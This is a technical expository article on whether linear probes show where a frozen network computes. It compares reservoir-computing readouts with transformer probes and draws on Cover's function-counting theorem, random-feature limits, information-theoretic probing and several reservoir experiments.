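# Do linear probes show where a frozen network computes? Evidence from reservoir computing and transformers

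## What are a reservoir, a readout and a linear probe?

A linear probe is a small model, usually a linear regression or a linear classifier, trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out what can be read from it. The network is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers have used probes to look for the direction of a cause in a language model's activity, or the number of objects in an image.

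Reservoir computing, a machine-learning method about fifteen years older than linear probing, has the same layout. An engineer feeds a signal into a network with fixed and usually random connections (the reservoir) and trains only a linear map (the readout) from the network's activity to the desired answer. In some tasks the readout does most of the computation, which raises the question of how much the reservoir contributes. The same question applies to probes, because when a probe predicts a quantity correctly, the network may have computed that quantity, or the probe may have computed it from other information in the network's activity.

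### The reservoir and its readout

A neural network is made of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so the activity at each time step depends on the previous step's activity as well as the new input. The loops give the network a memory but also make it hard to train. A tiny change in the weights can abruptly change how the whole network behaves, and training by small corrections may then never settle (Lukoševičius, Jaeger and Schrauwen, 2012, *Reservoir Computing Trends*).

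Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, got around this by leaving the loops untrained. In the notation now common, and without optional extras, his echo state network is

x(t) = tanh(W x(t−1) + W_in u(t) + b)

y(t) = W_out x(t) + c

Here u(t) is the input at step t and x(t) is the hidden state, the vector of all the units' activities at that step. Tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1. The designer draws the recurrent weights W, the input weights W_in and the offsets b at random, may rescale them, and then keeps them fixed. Training adjusts only W_out and c.

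That training is ordinary linear regression. One runs the reservoir on a training signal, throws away the first stretch, records the remaining states, and picks the W_out and c that minimise the squared difference between y(t) and the target. The more usual choice is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights so that the fit does not lean on accidents of the data. If the matrix X holds one recorded state per column (with a 1 appended to each, to take care of c) and Y holds the targets, the solution is

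[W_out, c] = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

There is nothing iterative here and no risk of getting stuck in a poor solution.

Jaeger's first example is small enough to follow in full. He wired 100 units at random, with only 5% of the possible connections present, and drove them with the sine wave sin(n/5). The target was half the seventh power of that sine. He ran 300 steps, dropped the first 100, and fitted 100 output weights to the other 200. The mean squared error was about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the training data and 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the test. (He also put a tanh on the output, but fitted the weights to the target with that tanh undone, so the regression stayed linear.)

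No weighted sum of the current input gives the seventh power, so the distorted waveforms inside the reservoir were necessary. But nobody designed the reservoir to compute a seventh power, and another set of sufficiently varied waveforms with the same period would presumably have worked as well. The readout supplied the weights that combined the waveforms into the target. The reservoir seems to have supplied the waveforms, but it is much less clear that it computed the seventh power.

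At about the same time, Maass, Natschläger and Markram independently arrived at the same idea while working on models of the brain. *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002) calls their version the liquid state machine and compares it to a liquid into which pebbles are dropped one after another. The ripples at any moment carry traces of the recent pebbles, so an observer could in principle work back from the ripples to the pebbles. Their reservoir was a simulated circuit of spiking neurons, but *An introduction to reservoir computing* (te Vrugt, 2025) describes an experiment that used a real bucket of water as the reservoir for a classification task.

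A useful reservoir must have fading memory, which means that the traces of past inputs die away like ripples. Maass and colleagues say a system has fading memory if, for any input signal u and any tolerance ε, there are a time span T and a distance δ such that every signal v that stays within δ of u over the last T steps gives an output within ε of the output for u. In other words, knowing the recent input approximately is enough to get the output approximately right.

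A reservoir has the closely related echo state property if its hidden state eventually depends only on the input history, not on the state it started in. Jaeger gives a simple sufficient condition, which is that the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector, is below 1. If it is 0.9, two copies of the reservoir that start in different states but receive the same input get at least 10% closer at every step, because tanh never moves two numbers further apart. After 50 steps, less than 1% of the original difference is left. In practice, Jaeger found this condition stricter than necessary.

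The readout has no memory because it receives only the current state, so any information about earlier inputs must reach it through the reservoir. It is harder to tell how much of the transformation of that information happens in the reservoir and how much in the readout. The division is even less clear in the versions of both Jaeger and Lukoševičius and colleagues, where the readout may also receive the current input u(t) directly, so part of the answer can bypass the reservoir.

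### The transformer and its residual stream

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at one position as a residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its result:

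h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from other positions, which in most language models are only earlier ones. The feedforward part works on each position separately and contains the layer's other main nonlinearity. The vector h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ.

After the last layer, an output matrix, often called the unembedding, turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this step as a linear map, followed by a function that converts the scores into next-token probabilities. Most models also rescale the vector just before the output matrix. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rescaling and the matrix together as the model's own final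 linear readout, which is a helpful way to think of them here.

The stream is a sum, so it still contains the original embedding at every layer unless some layer has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues trace a direct path from embedding to output that skips all the layers. This path can do little more than predict which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But because the embedding persists, a probe on a middle layer may succeed partly by reading the input itself, much as a reservoir's readout may draw on u(t).

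### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe under that name. They worked with image classifiers. At each layer k they took the hidden state h_k and trained a separate classifier on it,

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The labels were the image classes on which the network itself had trained, though the same procedure works for any label a researcher can supply. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked the training signal from flowing back, so that the measurement could not alter the thing measured.

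Recent papers still use linear probes in much the same way. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses a separate linear classifier for each layer of its transformers at each saved stage of training, and scores each classifier on an independent test set. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), the probe takes the hidden state at the position where the model produces its yes-or-no answer, possibly from an earlier layer. The model's weights stay at their released values.

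### One form, different circumstances

Let x now stand for the whole input, whether that is the history of a signal or the text up to some position, and let f(x) be the hidden state it produces. Then the reservoir computer and the probed transformer have the same form,

y = W f(x) + c

with f fixed and only W and c open to training. (For a classifier, y is a score that a further function turns into a probability.) Whatever mathematics limits a linear readout of a fixed f therefore applies to both.

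The line between the two kinds of f is not very sharp. *Frozen in Time* (2025) uses random, frozen transformer blocks as the reservoir and trains the layers around them. In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) test reservoirs on a task usually given to transformers, predicting the next character, using Shakespeare's text. They matched the models on the number of trained weights, from about 15,000 to 155,000, and measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct character a higher probability. Uniform guessing among their 59 characters would score about 4.08. The best transformer reached 1.67, the best random reservoir with a linear readout 2.01, and a reservoir with a more elaborate, nonlinear readout 1.73. So a model with a random f can predict text much better than uniform guessing, but the 2.01 alone doesn't show how much the reservoir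 contributed. Measuring that would require the score of the same readout trained directly on the characters.

A good score means something different for a reservoir than for a transformer. A standard reservoir is random and was not shaped by the task, so no one would conclude from a successful readout that the reservoir had learned the answer. A transformer's weights come from long training, and it is quite plausible that training built in the quantity a probe is trained to predict. But the probe's score alone cannot show how much of its success is due to training and how much a random network of the same shape would also have allowed.

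Unlike a probe, a reservoir's readout is also part of the working system, which has no output without it. Even if the readout does most of the computation, the system as a whole still does it. A transformer runs the same with or without a probe, so anything the probe computes is not part of the transformer's computation.

The transformer's downstream layers also take in the hidden state, and may use it quite differently from a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a small example in which the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the last hidden state equals Z. A linear probe on that state is right every time. The model's scores are also a linear readout of the state, but its score for answer 0 is always 0 and its score for answer 1 is Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers 0 and is right half the time.

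### Scores and held-out data

Researchers score a probe for a numerical quantity by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the mean. On new data, it can do worse than that and have a negative R². *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) describes a reservoir added to a pretrained transformer. A linear probe on the reservoir's state recovered the number of passes since a certain trigger last occurred, with an R² of 0.995. The same kind of probe on the current input alone reached 0.16. The gap is good evidence that the reservoir's state held information about the past that was missing from the current input.

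Accuracy can mislead for yes-or-no quantities. If 95% of cases are negative, a probe that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

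Both measures are informative only on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit the probe. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,000 numbers has 4,000 adjustable weights, and with 1,000 training examples it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Alain and Bengio faced an extreme version of this problem. The early layers of one of their networks had a few million features, so they reduced the number before fitting their probes.

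A held-out test proves more when the new data differ more from the old. Jaeger's sine wave is an easy case because later cycles look almost exactly like earlier ones. For language models, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* calls for a test on an independent prompt template, so that a probe cannot succeed by picking up the wording of one template. Even a strict held-out test does not show whether the probe found the quantity or learned to construct it. Researchers use control tasks with arbitrary labels to investigate this.

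### Decodable, computed, used

Three claims tend to run together when someone reports that a layer "represents" a quantity.

The weakest claim is that the quantity is linearly decodable from the hidden state, meaning that a weighted sum of the state's components predicts it on held-out data. A probe measures this, and there is little dispute about it when the test is done properly.

A stronger claim is that the network computed the quantity at that place. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reserves "computed" for quantities that causally help to form the answer. When the aim is to locate a computation, the word means that the network's operations at that layer produced the quantity in a form the previous layer did not offer. The definition refers to form because, as Alain and Bengio point out, processing an input can never add information about it. A photograph of a lion and the same file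 printed as hexadecimal code contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. In this example, the computation is the conversion of the code into the picture. In transformers, attention can also carry a finished quantity from one position to another. A probe at the receiving position will then start to succeed at a layer that only transported the result.

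The remaining claim is that the network uses the quantity, so changing it inside the network would change the network's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that can be decoded from a state and information that later computation uses. They recommend removing or altering the information to see whether later states or behaviour change as expected. They add that an effect on behaviour still does not settle what role the altered component plays.

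Models don't always use the information that probes can decode, and they can use information that probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the positions showing the objects, but replacing the activity there with activity from another run no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered the count poorly there.

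## What can a linear readout do by itself?

A linear readout multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It can pick out some numbers, average others and cancel the rest, but it cannot multiply two of them together or count one only when another is positive. The frozen network has to do any step of that kind before the readout is applied. The readout can still contribute a good deal, depending on how many numbers it receives and how varied they are.

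### A product from two fixed units

A linear readout cannot compute the product of two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each either +1 or −1. The product is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose w1x1 + w2x2 + c gave the product in all four cases. Then w1 + w2 + c = 1 when both inputs are +1, and −w1 − w2 + c = 1 when both are −1. Adding these equations gives c = 1. The two cases in which the inputs differ give c = −1 in the same way, which is a contradiction. The least-squares fit to the four cases sets w1, w2 and c to zero, for an R² of 0.

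Now put a fixed layer of two units in between,

a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)

where ReLU, a common nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

| x1 | x2 | a | b | a + b − 1 | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The readout a + b − 1 equals the product of the two inputs, and a − b equals their sum. Other weights give other functions, such as a/2, which is 1 if both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise.

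Neither the fixed layer nor the readout computed the product alone. The layer provided the ReLU's nonlinearity, which no linear readout can supply, and the readout's weights determined which function was computed. Nothing in the layer is specific to the product, and a probe trained for the sum would also have scored perfectly. If the network had a later layer that added a and b, the network itself would compute the product, but a probe on a and b would score the same with or without that layer.

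The layer also loses information about x1. Both mixed cases give a = b = 0, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can always recover x1 from the two units. The best prediction, (a − b)/2, has an R² of 0.5, while a probe on the raw inputs would recover x1 exactly.

### How many labellings can a probe fit?

There are 16 ways to label the four input pairs "yes" or "no", and a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in 14 of them. The two exceptions are the product and its opposite. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the count for any number of points. He assumed that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. A linear classifier with a bias (the constant c) on n dimensions can then fit

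2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

labellings of m points, where C(m−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m − 1. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For points that are not in general position, the same formula is an upper limit, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves.

Cover's argument, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces, adds the points one at a time. A line can produce all 8 labellings of three corners of a square. For 6 of these, a line that separates the yeses from the noes can also pass through the fourth corner, and tilting it slightly gives that corner either label. For the other 2, the first three labels determine the fourth. A line can therefore produce 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 labellings of all four corners.

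Dividing the count by all 2^m labellings gives the share that the classifier can fit, which equals the chance that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n heads. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common width for a language model, 4,097 points correspond to 4,096 tosses. These can never give more than 4,096 heads, so a probe can fit every labelling. With 8,194 points there are 8,193 tosses. "At most 4,096 heads" and "at most 4,096 tails" are then equally likely and exactly one of them must happen, so the share is exactly half. The share falls abruptly around this point. At 7,500 points a probe can still fit practically all labellings, but at 9,000 it can fit fewer than one in 10^16.

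If a frozen network's states are in general position, the number of ways a linear readout can split them into two classes depends only on the number of points and the number of output dimensions, not on what the network computes. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) states this version of Cover's theorem for points that have first gone through a fixed map. A trained transformer and a random map of the same width therefore have the same count, so we learn nothing about the network from a perfect fit to 4,000 training examples.

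It also reveals little about new examples. With 8,194 training points, about 98% of the labellings that a probe can fit leave the label of a new point undetermined, so two probes can agree on every training example and disagree on the new one. With 40,970 points, ten per probe parameter, about 11% still do. Only held-out data can show whether the fitted probe has picked up a regularity that extends past its training set. Even then, it remains unclear whether the network or the probe produced the regularity, since a probe that had learned a + b − 1 itself would pass any held-out test.

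Real hidden states may well not be in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They split such data into components and prove that the halfway point comes at twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If all the hidden states lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a probe without a bias would reach the halfway point at 200 examples instead of 8,192. So 8,194 is an upper limit, and a perfect fit to a few thousand examples is sometimes more impressive than the simple count suggests.

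Pavlic (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Cover's theorem in *Echo State Network / Reservoir Computing Explorer*, an interactive teaching page that uses the theorem to explain why a linear classifier can distinguish types of signal after a small reservoir has processed them. The classifier is right nearly 100% of the time, against about 50% for one that receives only the signal's last value, and Pavlic concludes that "the reservoir did the hard work". But the successful classifier receives each unit's root-mean-square activity over a stretch of time, so the reservoir's output is squared and averaged before the readout. The comparison classifier gets neither this extra processing nor the stretch of time. The reservoir probably does contribute, because its units respond differently to different frequencies, whereas sine waves of equal amplitude have the same root-mean-square whatever their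 frequency. Cover's theorem can't be used to measure that contribution, because it only counts how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can produce.

### Random features and their limits

A wide layer with random, untrained weights is in effect a reservoir without memory. Machine-learning researchers call its units random features. The model is

y = u1 f1(x) + u2 f2(x) + … + ur fr(x)

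and training adjusts only the weights u. Random features can be surprisingly useful. In a small image classifier that had not yet had any training, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers cut a linear probe's test error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. The first ReLU made the biggest difference.

*On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) proves that random ReLU features with a linear readout are universal, so with enough features and data the error approaches the lowest possible. The number of features needed depends on the function. For functions that are suitably bounded weighted averages of such random features, *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) shows that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of features,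 so halving the error takes about four times as many. Low-degree polynomials belong to this group, although the network size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the degree.

The same paper gives a simple example of how random features can limit a linear readout. Let x be d independent standard normal numbers, and let the target be a weighted sum of them, with a weight vector of length 1. Ordinary regression on x finds the target easily. Now replace x with r random weighted sums of x, where r is at most d/2. Any linear readout of these sums is still a weighted sum of x, but its weight vector must lie in the r-dimensional subspace that the random vectors span. The target's weight vector almost certainly lies well outside that subspace. For large d, the squared error is almost always at least a quarter of the target's variance, so R² is at most 0.75.

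Yehudai and Shamir's main result concerns a target that is a single ReLU neuron, ReLU(w·x + b), where w has length d³ and b is at most about 6d⁴ in size. They proved that for some such neuron, a readout of random features with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less must satisfy

r × max|u| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight, or both, must grow exponentially with d. The features may be almost anything, including the units of a deep random network, as long as their choice does not depend on the target and their outputs are not exponentially large. (They suspect that the condition on the weights is unnecessary, but did not prove it.)

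The proof adds together about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same weight direction to form a rapidly oscillating wave. If that direction is random, any fixed function has almost no correlation with the wave. A readout with modest weights adds up r fixed functions, each nearly uncorrelated with the wave, so it cannot approximate the wave unless r is enormous. If the readout could approximate every neuron in the sum well, it could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron it cannot approximate well.

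Gradient-based training, by contrast, learns single neurons with inputs of this kind quite easily. It can adjust the features to fit the target, which a readout of fixed features cannot do. Sun and Gilbert found a similar gap in experiments on compositions of functions, where networks with three trained layers did better than random ReLU features.

The theorem does not show that a probe with a good but imperfect score must be reading trained features. A neuron whose weight vector has length d³ can have outputs in the thousands even for d = 20, so a readout could have an error above the theorem's threshold of 1/50 and still have an R² close to 1. The theorem does show that generic features plus a linear readout are not a substitute for learned features at any practical width, which makes it reasonable to compare a trained network with a random one of the same size.

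### Information and accessibility

It is tempting to say that a successful probe found "information about" the label in the hidden state. In the technical sense of information, this is nearly always true and not very interesting. The mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. The data-processing inequality says that if R is computed from the input S alone, then

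I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

No layer can add information about the label. In the two-unit example, with all four input pairs equally likely, the input contains one bit of information about the product, and so do a and b together. The layer adds no information about the product, yet the R² of a linear probe for it rises from 0 to 1. Information about x1 falls from one bit to half a bit, because in half of the cases the units no longer distinguish its two possible values.

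Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument against probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the states, so the states hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then only measure a fact about the language.

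Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that the premise holds for the transformers behind most chatbots. With probability 1 over the random initial weights, different prompts lead to different final hidden states at the last position, both before training and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof requires smooth nonlinearities, so it does not cover the two-unit layer, where the ReLU has a kink and two inputs collide. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts pair by pair in several models and found no collisions. From the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they recovered the text of 100 prompts without error. Their method guesses the tokens one by one and runs the model on each guess to check whether the hidden state matches.

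Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. That seems right, but trained and untrained networks both keep all the information about their input, so they differ in how hard it is to extract, not in how much they keep. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of recovering the text to the computation required, since the answer is unique.

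Pimentel and colleagues called this property "ease of extraction" and admitted that they had no good definition of it. Their experiments show why one is needed. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the hidden states of BERT (a transformer that reads whole sentences) and from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's states must hold at least as much information as the word alone. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Even these flexible, multilayer probes could not extract all the information from a limited amount of data.

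One response is to define information relative to a learner with limited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) does this and proves that the data-processing inequality no longer holds under its definition, so processing can increase information. A linear probe does something similar but cruder by fixing the form of the readout in advance. Its held-out score measures how well a weighted sum fitted on a given number of examples can recover a quantity. This score can rise from one layer to the next without contradicting information theory.

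### The argument from computational difficulty

If a probe measures accessibility, a high score doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did. In an online forum exchange about hidden reasoning in language models, one participant offered an argument that would settle this for some tasks. Suppose a linear probe consistently retrieves the solution to a hard computational problem from a network. One weighted sum is far too little computation to solve the problem, so the network must have done almost all of the work.

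The participant's extreme example was a large number n, the product of two primes p and q, with p the smaller. If a probe could retrieve the remainder when p is divided by 3, the network must have done much of the work of factorising n, even if it never used that remainder in its own calculations. The participant conceded that the solution might take ten layers of computation, with the network performing nine and the probe the last, so the claim is only that the network does "almost all" of the work. The two-unit example shows the same thing on a small scale.

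Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers some support. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the claim that a waterfall could count as playing chess if its physical states were suitably labelled as chess positions and moves. The essay replies that someone would have to translate each position into a state of the waterfall and then translate the final state back into a move. Any procedure that could do this would almost certainly be solving the chess problem itself, with the waterfall contributing nothing. Complexity theorists rule out such cases by allowing only translations too weak to solve the problem on their own. A linear probe is about as weak as a translator can be, so the argument is sound in this respect.

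The word "hard" causes more confusion. In complexity theory it describes how the work grows as the inputs get larger, usually in the worst case, and for many problems it rests on unproved conjectures. It doesn't directly describe the difficulty of a particular test set. The forum exchange began with a proposal to probe for solutions to the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The general problem is a standard example of a hard problem, but the proposal suggested ten items, which have only 1,024 possible selections. If the limit exceeds their total weight, the answer is to take everything.

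The 2011 essay gives an even simpler case. People find it very hard to tell whether a given large number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but anyone can tell when the number ends in 0, as 432,150 does. The prime-factor example has the same weakness. If the smaller prime is 5, the last digit of n reveals it, so a network that had only learned a few divisibility rules would score well on a test set with many small primes.

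The argument therefore works only if the test inputs themselves are hard, including for any shortcut that the network and the probe could compute together. The inputs must also be new to the probe, because it learns from solved examples and, by Cover's count, its weights can store arbitrary yes-or-no answers to about 4,000 of them. Finally, the probe must retrieve the solution almost perfectly, because partial success may come from an easily computed property that correlates with the solution.

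*An experiment on hidden cognition* has this last problem. It used short user profiles and a rule with several nested conditions. For example, the rule held for employed men only if they had a doctorate, and for women with a premium account only if their connection was secure. Before the language model was trained on the rule, a linear probe was already 74% accurate at predicting whether the rule held, compared with 50% for guessing. Gender alone accounts for much of this difference. Given the proportions in the data, answering "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man would be right about 65% of the time.

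The author then trained the model to include some form of the word "surprise" in its answer whenever the rule held, and the probe reached 100% from layer 13 onward. Further training removed the behaviour, and the probe's accuracy fell to around 90%. The author could not say what 90% meant. The rise from 74% to 100% is much easier to interpret, and it is good evidence because the same kind of probe had failed on the same model before training. This evidence does not depend on complexity theory, since a few lines of code can evaluate the rule.

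In a comment, the author also described a quick test in which a model was asked to find the median of a list, with one version giving it a reason to refuse. Probes retrieved the answer about equally well in both versions, which the author took as a sign that the model was still solving the problem while refusing. The example list was 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21, 28. Its median and mean are both 25, and a mean is a weighted sum, so a probe that had only learned to average the numbers would have given the right answer on that list without the network sorting anything. Lists such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 100 would distinguish the two, since the median is 4 and the mean is above 17.

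## How much of the work does the readout do in reservoir experiments?

An experimenter can separately change a reservoir computer's recurrent connections, its neurons' fixed nonlinearity and its trained readout. A task does not require recurrence if the system can still do it without the recurrent connections, and it does not require the nonlinearity if the system can still do it with neurons that only add and scale their inputs. The most direct test of how much the readout contributes is the readout-only baseline, in which the same readout is trained on the input without a reservoir.

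In *Illuminating the black box of reservoir computing*, Metzner, Kinfe and colleagues (2026) make changes of this kind in four small artificial tasks. Their standard reservoir has 50 tanh neurons, with weak random connections between all of them and a small random offset for each. They reset every neuron to zero before each example, so nothing carries over from the previous one. They fit the readout by least squares, usually on 5,000 examples, and test it on another 5,000.

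### Remembering a sequence

In the memory task, four vectors enter the reservoir one after another. Each consists of five random numbers between −1 and 1, and only the first five neurons receive them directly. The readout has to reproduce each vector from the reservoir's state five steps later. The accuracy is

A = 1 / (1 + RMSE / SD)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error and SD is the standard deviation of the target. Always answering with the mean gives 0.5. The standard reservoir scored 0.892, which sounds mediocre but means that the typical error was only 12% of the standard deviation. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.985.

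This task does need recurrence. When Metzner and colleagues made the connections extremely weak, accuracy fell to 0.5, presumably because the signals could not spread beyond the first five neurons before the next vector overwrote them. A network in which each neuron connected only to itself also failed.

The nonlinearity, however, made performance worse. Purely linear neurons were almost perfect over a wide range of connection strengths. Tanh neurons did almost as well when their inputs were ten times smaller, which kept them on the nearly straight part of the curve. Linear neurons work well because each holds a weighted sum of past inputs, and there are 50 such sums but only 20 input numbers in an example. The readout can therefore usually find weights that keep the required number and cancel the others. Metzner and colleagues conclude that in a reservoir of this kind, "the readout performs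 most of the reconstruction".

A readout-only baseline would perform at chance here if it received only the current vector, because the vectors are independent of each other, but perfectly if it received the last several, because it would only have to copy one of them. The reservoir only kept the past inputs available. A newer method, next generation reservoir computing, drops the reservoir and gives the readout past inputs directly, along with fixed nonlinear functions of them.

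### Classifying patches

For the second task, Metzner and colleagues divided a square into a 6 by 6 grid of patches and randomly assigned half of the patches to each of two classes. The reservoir computer had to classify points from their two coordinates. Both coordinates went to all 50 neurons, and the readout received the state immediately. The reservoir computer classified about 96.5% of the points correctly, and removing all the recurrent connections did not change its accuracy.

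The recurrent weights could not have affected the result, because every neuron starts at zero and the recurrent term W x(t−1) is therefore zero at the only step that counts. The reservoir is then a single layer of random features. The result shows that the task can be solved without recurrence, but not whether recurrence would help or hurt.

Linear neurons failed on the patches. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a linear reservoir that processes a single input amounts to a readout-only baseline.

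The group had already run the actual baseline, a readout alone, in *Nonlinear Neural Dynamics and Classification Accuracy in Reservoir Computing* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2024). They compared it with a reservoir of ten neurons, first linear and then tanh. Each of the four tasks was to sort points in a square into two classes. A straight line separates the classes in the first task, and a circle separates them in the second. The third task is XOR, which is related to the product in the two-unit example, and the fourth again uses patches.

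| Task | Readout alone | Linear reservoir | Tanh reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Circle | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| XOR | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Patches | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The first two columns are nearly the same, as expected. The reservoir contributed nothing on the line task, though its score of 0.96 alone would not show this. On the other three tasks, the readout needed the tanh.

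The reservoir needed little nonlinearity to solve the circle task. The activity of its tanh neurons differed from that of linear neurons by only about 1%, and the classes were separable only in the fourth and fifth principal components, along which the states vary relatively little. When Metzner and colleagues stretched the tanh until it looked straight over the range of its inputs, accuracy was still around 0.9.

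But when they removed the neurons' random offsets, accuracy on the circle fell to chance. A circular boundary depends on the squares of the coordinates. Near zero, tanh(u) is roughly u − u³/3, which has no squared term, but adding an offset c gives tanh(u + c), which does. The readout succeeded by magnifying this tiny squared term, which would not exist without both tanh's curve and the offsets. The simulation had no noise. In a physical reservoir, noise of 1% would presumably drown out so small a term.

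The shape of the curve also mattered in the later study. On one layout of the patches, accuracy was 0.703 with an almost straight tanh, 0.974 with a tanh three times as steep as the standard, and 0.855 with one thirty times as steep. The readout could adapt in each case, but it could not make up for an unsuitable nonlinearity.

### Predicting a cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off and all change together according to a fixed rule. The third task uses ten cells and Rule 110, under which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. If l, m and r are the left, middle and right cells, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the middle cell becomes

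m + r − m·r − l·m·r

No linear classifier can follow this rule. Switching r on must turn the result on when l and m are both off, and turn it off when both are on, so the weight on r would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

Metzner and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if all ten cells were right. The standard reservoir was correct on 36.9% of the test states, a reservoir of 100 neurons on 86.9%, and one of 200 neurons on all of them. Linear neurons failed completely. The steepness of the tanh mattered, as it did with the patches. With a curve one-twentieth as steep, 50 neurons reached about 82%.

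The test was easier than it looks, though. Ten cells have only 1,024 possible states, and Metzner and colleagues drew 512 at random for training and 512 for testing, with repeats allowed. They report that 244 states occurred only in the test set. With draws of this size, the readout should already have trained on about 39% of the test cases. A lookup table of the training examples would therefore score about 39%, slightly more than the standard reservoir. The perfect score with 200 neurons is much more convincing, because it includes all 244 new states.

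A linear readout on the cells themselves could also beat the standard reservoir. Using a weighted sum and a threshold, it can predict that a cell will be on if the cell or its right neighbour is on now. This is wrong only where three adjacent cells are all on, and 504 of the 1,024 states have no such triple, so the readout would predict 49% of the states perfectly. Least squares does not find these weights. Its best fit to the rule leaves three of the eight possible neighbourhoods exactly on the threshold, so the complete failure of the linear neurons is partly due to the fitting method. A badly trained readout-only baseline can make the reservoir look better than it is.

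The paper leaves unclear whether this task needs recurrence. It lists the automaton among the tasks that needed no repeated updating of the reservoir, but elsewhere says that the recurrent updates are required. It reports no run without the recurrent connections. The rule involves products of at most three cells, and ten cells give 176 such products, counting the single cells and a constant. So 200 differently weighted tanh neurons could plausibly supply everything the readout needs without recurrence.

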